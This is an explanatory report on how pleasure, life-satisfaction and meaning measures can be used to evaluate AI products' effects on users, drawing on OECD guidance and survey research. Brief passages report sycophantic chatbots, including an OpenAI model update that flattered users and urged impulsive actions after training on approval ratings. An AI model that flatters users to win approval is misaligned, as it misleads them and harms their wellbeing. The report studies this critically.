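# Choosing between pleasure, life-satisfaction and meaning measures when evaluating how AI products affect their users

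## What are the three kinds of wellbeing measure, and why does the choice matter for AI products?

Conversations with an AI chatbot can be enjoyable and still leave people less satisfied with their lives some weeks later than people who carried on as usual. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) found the drop in life satisfaction, and *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the same people rated the conversations as enjoyable.

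Whether an AI product, such as a companion app, an AI tutor or an algorithmic social media feed, appears to benefit its users depends on what an evaluator asks them. Researchers call what these questions measure subjective wellbeing, meaning how people experience and judge their own lives. Wellbeing in a wider sense also includes income, health and safety. The standard definitions come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that writes guidelines for national statistics offices. By 2023, close to 90% of its members collected data on life satisfaction, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

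### Affect, life satisfaction and meaning

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into three components: affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia.

Experienced affect, also called the hedonic side of wellbeing, is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment or over a short recent period such as yesterday. A typical question, from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is how happy a person felt yesterday, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). For people who keep a diary of their day, the OECD suggests rating each episode from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Evaluations of AI products also need to separate in-session affect, which people report during or just after using a product, from affect over the whole day, because the two can differ. Someone may enjoy an hour with a chatbot but have a duller evening because that hour replaced a phone call to a friend.

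Life satisfaction, also called evaluative wellbeing, is a person's own overall judgement of how their life is going. The OECD asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", again on a scale from 0 to 10. Its guidance to interviewers says the question is meant to capture a considered judgement rather than the person's current mood. People may make this judgement by comparing their life with one they would regard as appropriate, as the OECD (2025) notes in an annex to the same guidelines. Their answer can therefore change because their life has changed or because their standard has. For example, a feed full of other people's holidays could in principle lower someone's life satisfaction by raising their standard, even if their own life stayed the same.

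A sense of meaning is the feeling that one's life has purpose and that what one does is worthwhile. The OECD asks people to what extent they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", from 0 to 10, and warns translators not to confuse this with whether life is worth living. Meaning is the most commonly measured part of eudaimonia, a Greek word for living well as distinct from feeling well. Eudaimonia also includes competence, autonomy and personal growth.

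In ordinary life, people often do well on one component of wellbeing and badly on another. In *Position*, a paper urging AI companies to offer a mode built for long-term wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) mention the athlete who is proud of training that hurts, and the person who enjoys scrolling through social media over a bag of snacks while knowing that neither does them much good. An AI tutor that makes a student struggle with a proof before helping might spoil the student's evening but add to their sense of accomplishment, while one that hands over the proof might do the reverse.

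Which component matters most is still an open question. The OECD holds that each has value in its own right and that a survey should ideally capture all three. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists hold that it consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, while desire theorists hold that it consists of getting what one wants, whatever one feels. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by people who work in AI, surveys these theories, finds no consensus, and recommends going ahead with imperfect measures. That seems right as a practical matter, but a company that measures only one component has taken a side in the dispute, even if unintentionally.

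### What product teams record instead

Most of the numbers a product team sees every day measure behaviour and approval, such as time spent, return visits and thumbs-up ratings. These are easy to collect in huge quantities. Time on a site is simple to log, as The Gradient's essay points out, whereas a felt sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship depends on parts of a user's life outside the app.

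Companies know that engagement is a poor guide to whether a product helps its users. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people return to what is useful. But people also return to things that harm them, such as cigarettes, so return visits alone don't show that a product is good for its users.

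A high return rate can accompany either better or worse wellbeing, so it cannot stand in for a wellbeing measure. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of first-year students in which those who texted with another student were the only group whose loneliness fell, and were also the most likely to keep going after the study ended. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people with a more sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters and agrees too readily, were more likely to return to it but ended up less satisfied with their in-person social life.

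Thumbs-up ratings are closer to a measure of how users feel during a session, but only loosely, because users are rating an answer and may feel wretched while doing so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings misled the company. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The new version turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it within days.

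The update's training had also included a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the same kind of approval helped both to train the model and to evaluate it. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests did not measure the right things. The episode shows that a product can win users' approval despite a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because OpenAI does not report asking users of either version how their days or their lives were going.

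Anderson and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and people make those judgements within a single session. Progress towards a goal, or less regret, shows up days or weeks later, and only if someone follows up. Training therefore relies on the in-session judgements because there are more of them.

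### Clinical screening

Questionnaires for depression and anxiety are easy to confuse with wellbeing measures because both contain questions about feeling low. The OECD separates them mainly by the period they cover. Affect questions cover feelings as people experience them, over a day at most where possible. Screening questions cover two or four weeks because clinicians are looking for feelings that persist. Most people are sad or worried on some days, which isn't unhealthy.

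The PHQ-4, a short screening questionnaire, has two questions about anxiety and two about depression, all covering the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more on either pair marks the person as at risk. This kind of cut-off works well for finding people who may need help, but less well for evaluating products. A product could make a million people's days slightly worse while only a few of them reached the cut-off, or make contented people more contented without changing the number marked as at risk. The OECD treats mental ill-health and positive mental states as related but distinct, so a low score on a depression screen doesn't show whether someone is satisfied with life or finds it meaningful.

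This report classes loneliness and time spent with friends, along with depression and anxiety, as psychosocial health, which overlaps with the three wellbeing measures but is distinct from them. The OECD has not decided whether social connection is part of subjective wellbeing or one of its causes. The classification matters for AI because loneliness is often the first thing chatbot researchers measure.

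### Randomised trials and effect sizes

People may report higher life satisfaction after a month with a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and questioned them at the start and in the fourth week. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The study had no comparison group, and its participants began with below-average life satisfaction. People tend to look for support when things are going badly, and bad patches often pass by themselves, so some improvement would be likely even if Ash did nothing.

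In a randomised trial, researchers deal with this problem by choosing at random who uses the product. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in mood, income, friendships and everything else, including things nobody asked about, and both will have bad patches and recoveries. If their answers differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the product.

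A trial's result is always relative to what the comparison group was doing. *Optimising for Flourishing* notes that one randomised trial of chatbots compared different modes of interaction, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without a chatbot. A trial like that can show which mode is better for people, but not whether they would be better off without a chatbot.

Researchers usually report the difference in standard deviations, or SDs. The standard deviation describes the normal spread of answers, roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. The calculation is:

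effect in SDs = (average of the treated group − average of the untreated group) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If life satisfaction is measured on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, and the untreated group averages 7.0 and the treated group 6.8, the difference is −0.2 points. Dividing by 2 gives an effect of −0.1 SD. The average would fall by the same amount if one person in five answered a point lower and everyone else gave the same answer as before. An SD of 2 is realistic, as the chapter *Inequality of wellbeing* gives a worldwide figure of 2.3 points before COVID-19.

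An effect of 0.1 SD is small for any one person, but the total could be large for a product with a billion users. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik call 0.10 SD a common benchmark in survey experiments. They calculated that a trial ending with 8,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 SD. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, a trial needs a little over 3,000 people, and one with a few hundred will usually miss it.

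Dividing by the spread puts different scales into common units, but it does not make them equally important. It also makes effects look smaller on noisy questions. If people answer one question more erratically than another, its spread is wider, so the same real change comes out as fewer SDs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) gives another reason for caution about effect sizes. It reworked more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to test what happens if people do not treat the steps on a survey scale as exactly equal. The direction of an effect almost always stayed the same, but comparisons of the sizes of different effects were unreliable.

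### Opposite signs, or one measure moving alone

Two measures can conflict by moving in opposite directions. A product might raise experienced affect by 0.1 SD and lower life satisfaction by 0.1 SD, so whether an evaluator recommended it would depend on which of the two they measured. The measures can also rank two products differently, if people feel better day to day with one but are more satisfied with their lives with the other. Differences in how people use scales are less likely to change the direction of an effect than its size, so it is hard to attribute opposite signs to them, provided that the trial was large enough to establish both signs.

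One measure can also change while another does not. In the student experiment that UBC News describes, people reported less negative mood after chatting with the bot than after writing in a journal, but their loneliness, a longer-standing problem, did not fall. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped the chatbot would cure loneliness, but it is no reason to call the product harmful, because neither measure got worse.

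Claims that a measure did not change deserve more suspicion than they usually get. If a product raises affect by 0.10 SD and life satisfaction by 0.04 SD, a trial of 8,000 people will probably detect the first effect and miss the second. The headline would then be that the product improves mood and does nothing for life satisfaction, when both rose.

Users enjoyed their conversations with the chatbot (in-session affect), but their life satisfaction fell. Fréget and colleagues also found a rise in depressive affect, so users' feelings beyond the conversations worsened along with their life satisfaction. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the result as evidence that pleasure and life satisfaction generally move in opposite directions.

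From here on, "reversal" means that two measures change in opposite directions. It excludes cases in which only one measure changes, because those call for a different decision. When one measure improves and the others stay the same, a company or regulator has to judge whether the gain is worth having. In a reversal, they have to accept a loss on one measure for the sake of another.

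## How is experienced affect measured, and what does it miss?

Feelings change throughout the day, so anyone measuring experienced affect has to decide how often to ask about them and how soon after they occur. Asking often and promptly gives the most accurate record, but it costs more and interrupts people. Common methods range from questions asked during the day to questionnaires about the past month.

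### Adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed a definition of what all these methods should estimate. Suppose a person could report at every moment how good or bad they felt, with zero for neutral. Their total experienced utility over a period would be the sum of those reports, each multiplied by how long the feeling lasted:

total experienced utility = (feeling 1 × its duration) + (feeling 2 × its duration) + …

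An hour rated +3 followed by three hours rated +1 gives a total of 6, or an average of 1.5 over the four hours. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, explains that Kahneman thought reports made in the moment came closer to "objective happiness" than later judgements do. The reports are still subjective, but the total is more objective because a fixed rule adds them up, so the person doesn't have to do it from memory.

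The sum rests on strong assumptions. A step from 2 to 3 has to mean as much as a step from 6 to 7, and an hour has to count the same whenever it comes, so a good evening is worth no more after a bad day than before one. The position of zero also matters when periods differ in length, because it determines whether an extra hour adds to the total or subtracts from it. It doesn't affect comparisons of average feelings between two groups over days of the same length, which is the usual case in a product trial.

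### Experience sampling

Experience sampling comes closest to Kahneman's definition. In the typical version, described in the National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013), a person carries a device for a week or so and answers a short survey whenever it prompts them. The OECD cites a 2021 Statistics Canada pilot whose app prompted people up to five times a day for thirty days. Each time, they reported how happy, anxious, relaxed, focused or in control of their emotions they felt. A 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook used text messages instead. Researchers average each person's ratings. If the prompts arrive at random times, that average estimates the person's average over the whole waking day.

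Prompts can also follow an event, such as closing an app. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, treat timed and event-based prompts as separate methods for studying users. A question that appears when someone closes a chatbot measures only in-session affect. Random prompts measure affect across the day but seldom arrive while the chatbot is in use. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and chats for 10 minutes a day will be chatting during about one prompt in 96, which yields one or two in-session ratings over a month of five prompts a day. A study comparing the session with the day therefore needs both kinds of prompt.

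People answer about 79% of prompts on average, with large differences between studies, according to m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, a summary from a team that makes experience-sampling software. Asking more often seems to reduce compliance less than one might expect. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* lists several experiments that varied the number of daily questionnaires, including one that compared 3, 6 and 12 a day for two weeks. None found a difference in compliance. Reviews that pool many studies have more mixed results.

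I would worry more about which prompts people miss.

If people ignore survey prompts on their phones while deep in conversation with a companion app, the average will leave out the moments an evaluator wants to know about.

A single rating also contains random error, which is hard to measure because a difference between one rating and the next may reflect a real change in feeling. Researchers can estimate the error by repeating a question within the same short survey. *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling* (2022) recommends including some form of repeat test and warns against ignoring measurement error. Random errors largely cancel out over a hundred ratings, so they affect a comparison of two groups less than an attempt to track one user's mood from hour to hour.

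### The day reconstruction method

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, introduced a less intrusive alternative that needs only one sitting. *As cold as a fish?*, a later study that used it, describes two phases. People first divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or commuting, and write a diary they know nobody else will see. They then record when each episode began and ended, what they were doing and how they felt. Writing the diary first reminds people of the ordinary parts of the day, which they would otherwise pass over in favour of the memorable ones.

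The standard version covers 4 positive and 8 negative feelings, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 6, according to a summary by the Harvard School of Public Health. Researchers usually score an episode by subtracting the average negative rating from the average positive one. They then weight the episodes by length to estimate Kahneman's average for the day.

Another score, the U-index, is the share of time people spend in episodes where their strongest feeling is negative. It only requires people to rank their own feelings, so it still works if some of them never use the top of a scale. However, it treats mild irritation and despair alike.

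In the 2004 study, 909 employed women used the method, and their answers closely matched established results from experience sampling. This is good evidence that the method captures general patterns, such as which activities people enjoy, but weaker evidence that it measures each individual accurately. When Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between the first and second affect scores were roughly 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others.

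A full reconstruction can take most of an hour, so statistics offices use shorter versions. In the American Time Use Survey, respondents report how happy, tired, stressed, sad or in pain they felt during three episodes picked at random from their diary. According to the OECD, this gives more detail about particular feelings but a less accurate score for any one person's day. The OECD prefers a single rating of pleasantness for every episode, which adds about five minutes to a diary.

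Day reconstruction suits products that people use in long blocks, such as an AI tutor in the afternoon or a companion app in the evening. It works less well for a chatbot that someone opens twenty times a day for a minute or two, since few people would list those moments as episodes. With users' consent, a company could fill some of the gap by matching its usage logs to the diary.

### Questions about yesterday

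The easiest way to measure how someone felt over a whole day is to ask them about yesterday. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (2014), Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues compared several wordings of this question in a panel of American adults. About 4,000 people answered two surveys, on average 27 days apart, with the wording randomly assigned each time.

Questions with five possible answers, from "not at all" to "very", gave more reliable data than yes-or-no questions such as "Did you experience happiness during a lot of the day yesterday?" Both types took about 8 seconds to answer, while a seven-point scale took about 17. Correlations between the two surveys ran from 0.28 to 0.49 for the yes-or-no questions and from 0.42 to 0.59 for the five-point ones.

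These correlations look low next to the 0.74 that the same study found for a life satisfaction question, but part of the gap is real. Someone's mood on a Tuesday in May and a Thursday in June ought to differ more than their view of their life. Asking on several days helps. If r is the correlation between single days, and the random variation on each day is independent, the reliability of an average over k days is:

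reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single answer to a question about feeling anxious yesterday had a reliability of 0.45. Asking the question on five days and averaging the answers would raise the reliability to 0.80 and take less than two minutes per person.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. When "how happy did you feel yesterday?" came straight after a question about life satisfaction, people's answers were more closely related to their life satisfaction than to their other feelings that day. Kapteyn and colleagues suspect that some people were still judging their lives as a whole. An AI evaluation that used this order could find a correlation between affect and life satisfaction that came partly from the questionnaire.

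The OECD recommends a set of up to nine questions about how people felt yesterday, which takes about three minutes. The four priority questions cover feeling happy, worried, calm and sad. These include pleasant and unpleasant feelings, both agitated and quiet, so they could show whether a social media feed made people more excited but less calm. With the full set, an evaluator can calculate each person's affect balance by subtracting the average of the five negative answers from the average of the four positive ones. Someone who averages 6 on the positive questions and 3 on the negative ones has a balance of +3, on a scale from −10 to +10.

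### Why the OECD took these questions out of its core set

The OECD's 2013 guidelines included three questions about how happy, worried and depressed people felt yesterday in the core set it wanted every country to use. The 2025 update removed them, mainly because they need large samples. Yesterday may have been someone's birthday or the day their car broke down, and such days balance out only in a big survey. The OECD considers the questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000. It also wanted a shorter core set, and affect, unlike life satisfaction, can't be summed up by a single question.

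In their place, the OECD added a question about average pain over the past seven days, rated from 0 to 10, which covers physical and psychological pain. It presents pain as one example of affect that works well as a single question, and doesn't claim that pain represents all the others. Common screening tools for depression and anxiety don't ask about pain, so the question is less likely to be confused with them, even with a week's recall.

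The OECD still considers the questions about yesterday's feelings valid and reliable. It keeps them in its extended set rather than its core set, replaces "depressed" with "sad", and tells countries that already use them to continue. This decision reflects the needs of national surveys, so it doesn't settle whether evaluators of AI products should measure affect. A lab that copied only the core set would ask chatbot users about pain but no other feeling.

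The concern about sample size also applies differently to a randomised trial. Unusual days, such as those with a birthday or a breakdown, will be about equally common in both groups, so they add noise to the comparison without biasing it. A trial with a few hundred people can reduce this noise by asking each person about several days.

### PANAS, SPANE and the trouble with memory

Questionnaires about longer periods are convenient because people fill them in once. The best known, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), lists ten positive words, such as "interested" and "enthusiastic", and ten negative ones, such as "nervous" and "upset". People rate each word from 1 to 5 for a period the researcher chooses, which gives separate positive and negative totals, each from 10 to 50.

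People tend to give similar ratings to the words within each PANAS set. *Do Existential Variables Mediate Between Religious-Spiritual Facets of Functionality and Psychological Wellbeing*, which used PANAS to ask about the previous weekend, cites internal consistency of 0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. Students' scores were less stable when they repeated the test, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.71.

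Surprisingly, the PANAS word list includes neither "happy" nor "sad". Lucas explains that its designers worked from a theory about particular kinds of positive and negative feeling. Many of the positive words describe energy and engagement, so a chatbot that left people contented and relaxed might barely change their score.

Lucas suggests that the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE) may suit some purposes better. People rate how often they felt each of twelve words, including "happy", "sad", "pleasant" and "contented", over the past four weeks, from 1 to 5. Subtracting the negative total from the positive one gives a balance between −24 and +24. Germany's long-running household survey has a shorter four-week scale that covers only anger, worry, happiness and sadness. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a correlation of 0.54 between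 scores on this scale taken four to seven weeks apart.

Four weeks is a long time to remember feelings. The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore, whose work Lucas summarises, argued that how people report a feeling depends on how long ago they had it. People report a current feeling by noticing it, and a recent one by recalling what happened. For more distant feelings, they rely increasingly on beliefs about how they usually feel in such situations. A person who believes that a companion app cheers them up may therefore report a cheerful month because of that belief. Similarly, an app could look worse than it is if its users have read that such apps are harmful.

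Memory also distorts how people add up discomfort over time. In an experiment published by Kahneman and three colleagues in 1993, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

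Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in 1996 among patients undergoing colonoscopies and another medical procedure. Patients' later judgements of their total pain followed the worst moment and the last few minutes (the peak-end effect), while the length of the procedure made little difference (duration neglect). Kahneman's sum, by contrast, doubles when a steady pain lasts twice as long.

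Ratings given at the end of a chatbot session can be distorted in the same ways. A user who gets wrong answers for an hour before the problem is solved may still rate the session highly. Someone who scrolls for two hours might give the same rating as someone who scrolls for ten minutes. Companies that use such ratings to train or choose products could improve little besides how conversations end.

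### How a better session can make a worse day

Suppose that a 10-minute chatbot session raises someone's mood by 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They are awake for 960 minutes, so the session adds very little to their average for the day:

10 × 2.5 ÷ 960 = +0.026 points

Now suppose that the session also lowers their mood by 0.1 point during the other 950 minutes, perhaps because they went to bed later:

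950 × (−0.1) ÷ 960 = −0.099 points

The whole day is about 0.07 points worse, even though the person sincerely reported feeling better while using the product. A fall of less than 0.03 points in the rest of the day would have cancelled the gain.

Averaging mood over the whole day can also favour a product. An AI tutor might make a student's mood 2.5 points worse for ten minutes and 0.1 point better for the rest of the day, because the homework is done. A company that asked only about the session would reject a tutor that improved the student's day. For heavy users, mood during the session has a larger effect on the day's average. Three hours at +2.5 points adds 0.47 points to that average, and mood in the remaining 13 waking hours would have to fall by nearly 0.6 points to cancel it.

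These figures are illustrative, and an effect as small as the one in the first example would be almost impossible to detect. If people's average daily mood varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, a drop of 0.07 points is less than 0.004 SD. By Fréget and colleagues' sample-size calculation, detecting it would take around two million people, which only the largest companies could manage. Measuring mood before the trial and on many days would reduce that number, but it would still be very large. An ordinary trial can detect only substantial changes in people's daily mood.

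The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* gives guidelines for AI products that respond to users' emotions. It recommends measuring feelings in the days or weeks after use where possible, because a product's immediate and long-term effects on experienced affect can conflict.

### What feelings leave out

Even a perfect record of someone's feelings might omit much of what they care about. People can be miserable for months while looking after a dying parent or writing a book, and many would still choose to do it again. The Hume Initiative's guidelines mention horror films, whose audiences pay to be frightened even though an affect scale would score that fear as negative.

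*Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* objects that an affect score applies the hedonist's standard to everybody, whereas a life satisfaction question lets people judge their lives by whatever they think important. If a user values an AI writing tool because it helped them finish a novel, an evaluator who measures only mood is judging the tool by a different standard from the user's.

Defenders of affect measures reply that people are poor judges of their own feelings over time. In the cold-water experiment, people chose to repeat the trial with more discomfort because they remembered it as less uncomfortable. People also mispredict their feelings. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, academics expected that being refused tenure, a permanent post, would make them unhappy for years, but those who had been refused it in recent years were about as happy as those who had got it. If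 people choose an AI companion based on such memories and forecasts, their choice is weak evidence that it makes their days better.

The reply is convincing about accuracy but leaves part of the objection unanswered. Someone can misremember how painful a marathon was and still be right that finishing it mattered to them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that he had changed his mind about defining wellbeing by experience alone, because that definition ignored people's goals. He thought it equally untenable to count only what people think when they look back and ignore how they feel as they live.

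## How are life satisfaction and a sense of meaning measured?

People answering a life satisfaction question decide for themselves how much each part of their life counts. They can let a good marriage outweigh a year of dull afternoons, whereas Kahneman's sum gives every hour the same weight. Questions about meaning also require a judgement, but researchers agree much less about what it should cover.

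### Three ways to ask about life satisfaction

The simplest measure of life satisfaction is the first question in the OECD's core set, which asks people how satisfied they are with life "these days" on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Statistics offices report the average and the share of people who answer 4 or lower, which the OECD counts as low life satisfaction. If a survey has room for only one question about wellbeing, the OECD recommends this one.

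The psychologist Hadley Cantril published a different question, the Cantril ladder, in 1965. People imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on now. Gallup uses the ladder in its World Poll, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers. The word "satisfaction" isn't in the ladder question, so someone content with a modest life might answer 9 to the OECD's question and 6 on the ladder.

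The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues introduced in 1985, has five statements. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, which gives a total between 5 and 35, with 20 as the neutral point. The first statement is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and the next two are about present conditions and satisfaction. The last two are about the past. The fourth is about having got the important things in life so far, and the fifth is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Using a chatbot for a month is unlikely to change anyone's answers to the last two much.

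People don't always read these questions as researchers intend. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Guzman and colleagues (2023) asked people which parts of life they had considered when answering life satisfaction, happiness and ladder questions, what period they had considered, and whether they had taken other people's wellbeing into account. The replies differed from researchers' assumptions and from one question to another. Small changes in wording brought people closer to the intended reading, so a lab that rewords a standard question may measure something else.

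### How stable the answers are, and what moves them

Kapteyn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between life satisfaction answers given 27 days apart, which is fairly high for a single question. Krueger and Schkade, who used a question with only four possible answers, found 0.59 over two weeks. The five-item scale had a higher correlation in its original tests, 0.82 among 76 students over two months, partly because a careless answer to one item matters less when there are four others. A later study found a correlation of 0.54 over four years, as one would expect if people's lives had changed.

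This stability helps a product trial. If researchers ask the question before the trial as well as after it, they can remove the part of the final answers that the first answers predict. With a correlation of r between the two, the share of the variation that remains is:

remaining variation = 1 − r²

A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, so a trial that would otherwise need a little over 3,000 people to detect an effect of 0.1 SD could detect it with about 1,400.

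Answers to satisfaction questions also predict what people do later. The OECD cites studies in which dissatisfaction with a job predicted quitting and dissatisfaction with a marriage predicted divorce. Overall life satisfaction correlates with later health and with voting. These findings are good evidence that the answers are informative, but they don't show that a product would make its users healthier by raising their life satisfaction by a tenth of a point, since the same circumstances could affect both satisfaction and health.

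Answers to life-satisfaction questions can change within weeks. The economist Angus Deaton analysed Gallup's daily interviews with Americans and found that ladder scores fell sharply in the autumn of 2008, as the financial crisis broke, and had largely recovered by the end of 2010. The chatbot trial by Fréget and colleagues detected a change in life satisfaction over a much shorter period. Life satisfaction can therefore change quickly enough to be measured in a product trial, although a product will usually have a much smaller effect than a recession or a divorce.

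### Passing mood and question order

In a 1983 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. The psychologists concluded that people use their current mood as a shortcut for judging their lives, but set it aside once they notice its cause.

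The experiment was small, and later work has not confirmed its result. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the life satisfaction of about a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered and found no reliable connection. Lucas and other colleagues later ran nine experiments on mood and found mostly small, inconsistent effects. Even a small effect could matter in an AI trial if one group answers right after a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. Sending the questionnaire at a fixed time, regardless of when people use the chatbot, removes most of that risk.

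Question order is a more serious problem. In a 1988 study by Fritz Strack and colleagues, students' happiness was almost unrelated to how often they went on dates when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Deaton found that when Gallup asked about politics just before the ladder, scores fell by nearly as much as they do when someone loses their job. Other studies have found much weaker order effects, so these two are probably near the upper end of the range.

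The OECD advises putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, after neutral ones about age or household, and never straight after questions about income, politics or discrimination. In a randomised trial, a poor question order shifts both groups' answers, so its effect mostly cancels out unless the earlier questions are about the product. Someone who has just answered ten questions about their AI companion will have it in mind when they judge their life, while someone in the comparison group has nothing similar to think about.

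People tend to report higher wellbeing in telephone surveys than in person, and lower wellbeing online. If a company compared its own online survey with a national average from telephone interviews, its users could appear less satisfied than the public only because the surveys were conducted differently.

### Getting used to things

People adapt to many changes, which could make life satisfaction a poor measure of how good those changes were. Lucas and colleagues used a 15-year survey of more than 24,000 Germans to track life satisfaction before and after people married or lost a spouse. Satisfaction rose slightly on average around a wedding, but the increase faded within a couple of years. Widowed people took about eight years to get close to their earlier level.

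People don't always adapt, however. In the same German survey, people who became unemployed didn't fully return to their former level of satisfaction, even after finding work. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

Some apparent adaptation may also come from people changing how they use the scale. A student whose AI tutor has helped her through calculus might rate her life a 7 both before and after, because her standard for an 8 has risen with her abilities. Her life has improved by her old standard but not by her new one, and an evaluator can't tell from the number alone which standard to prefer. An early effect seen in a four-week trial may fade, and a follow-up some months later would show whether it had.

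### People who use the scale differently

One person's 7 may be another's 8. To find out how much this matters, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave 3,358 people in an online survey questions that ought to have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle looks on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave high numbers for circles and similar items also tended to give high numbers for their own wellbeing. The researchers describe each person's habits with two quantities:

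reported score = shift + stretch × score on a common scale

Someone with a positive shift gives higher numbers throughout. Someone with a large stretch uses more of the scale, so the same improvement in their life changes their answer more.

About three-fifths of the differences in how people used the response scales were general habits that carried over from one kind of question to another. Correcting for them barely changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but changed several results for anxiety. The correction had its largest effect on inequality in wellbeing. When Benjamin and colleagues removed both scale habits and random error, the variance of wellbeing scores fell by more than half.

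This kind of noise makes effects look smaller when they are reported in standard deviations (SDs). The SD is the square root of the variance, so if half the variance is error and habit, an effect reported as 0.10 SD is about 0.14 SD of the real differences between people.

Random assignment deals with most of the remaining problem, because both groups will contain similar numbers of people who tend to give high scores. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer helps less than hoped, because the way people use the scale changes over time. In a second survey, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in people's stretch had persisted, but only about half of the variation in their shift had.

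Random assignment also doesn't help if the product itself changes how people use numbers. A month with a chatbot that praises every idea might conceivably make users give high scores more readily. Researchers could check for this by asking both groups about the circles as well.

Some people use only a few points on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that this habit is common enough to distort results and is more common among less educated people. A person who only answers 5 or 10 won't report a small improvement, so a trial may underestimate a product's effect on less educated users.

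### Can the answers rank two groups' averages?

A more fundamental objection is that, even if everybody uses the scale in the same way, the answers show who is more satisfied but not by how much. Nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6 (Fabian et al., 2024), yet averaging the answers assumes that it is. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that, without further assumptions, the answers can't establish which of two groups is happier on average, and that changing the spacing between the scale's points could overturn nearly every result in the field.

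Suppose everyone in a trial's comparison group answers 6, while half of the chatbot group answers 3 and half answers 8. If all steps on the scale are the same size, the comparison group averages 6 and the chatbot group 5.5, so the chatbot appears to do harm. But if the steps from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8 are each twice as large as the others, an answer of 8 counts as 10. The chatbot group's average is then 6.5, while the comparison group's is still 6, and the chatbot appears to do good.

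A formula in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, here put into words, shows when this can happen:

change in the average = sum over all steps of (size of the step × change in the share of people above that step)

In the example, the chatbot lowered the share of people above 3, 4 and 5 and raised the share above 6 and 7, so whether the average rose or fell depends on the relative sizes of the steps between scores. If a product lowers the share above some scores and raises it above none, respacing the scale can't turn the harm into a benefit. Bond and Lang's objection therefore applies most to products that help some users and harm others, which could well include AI companions.

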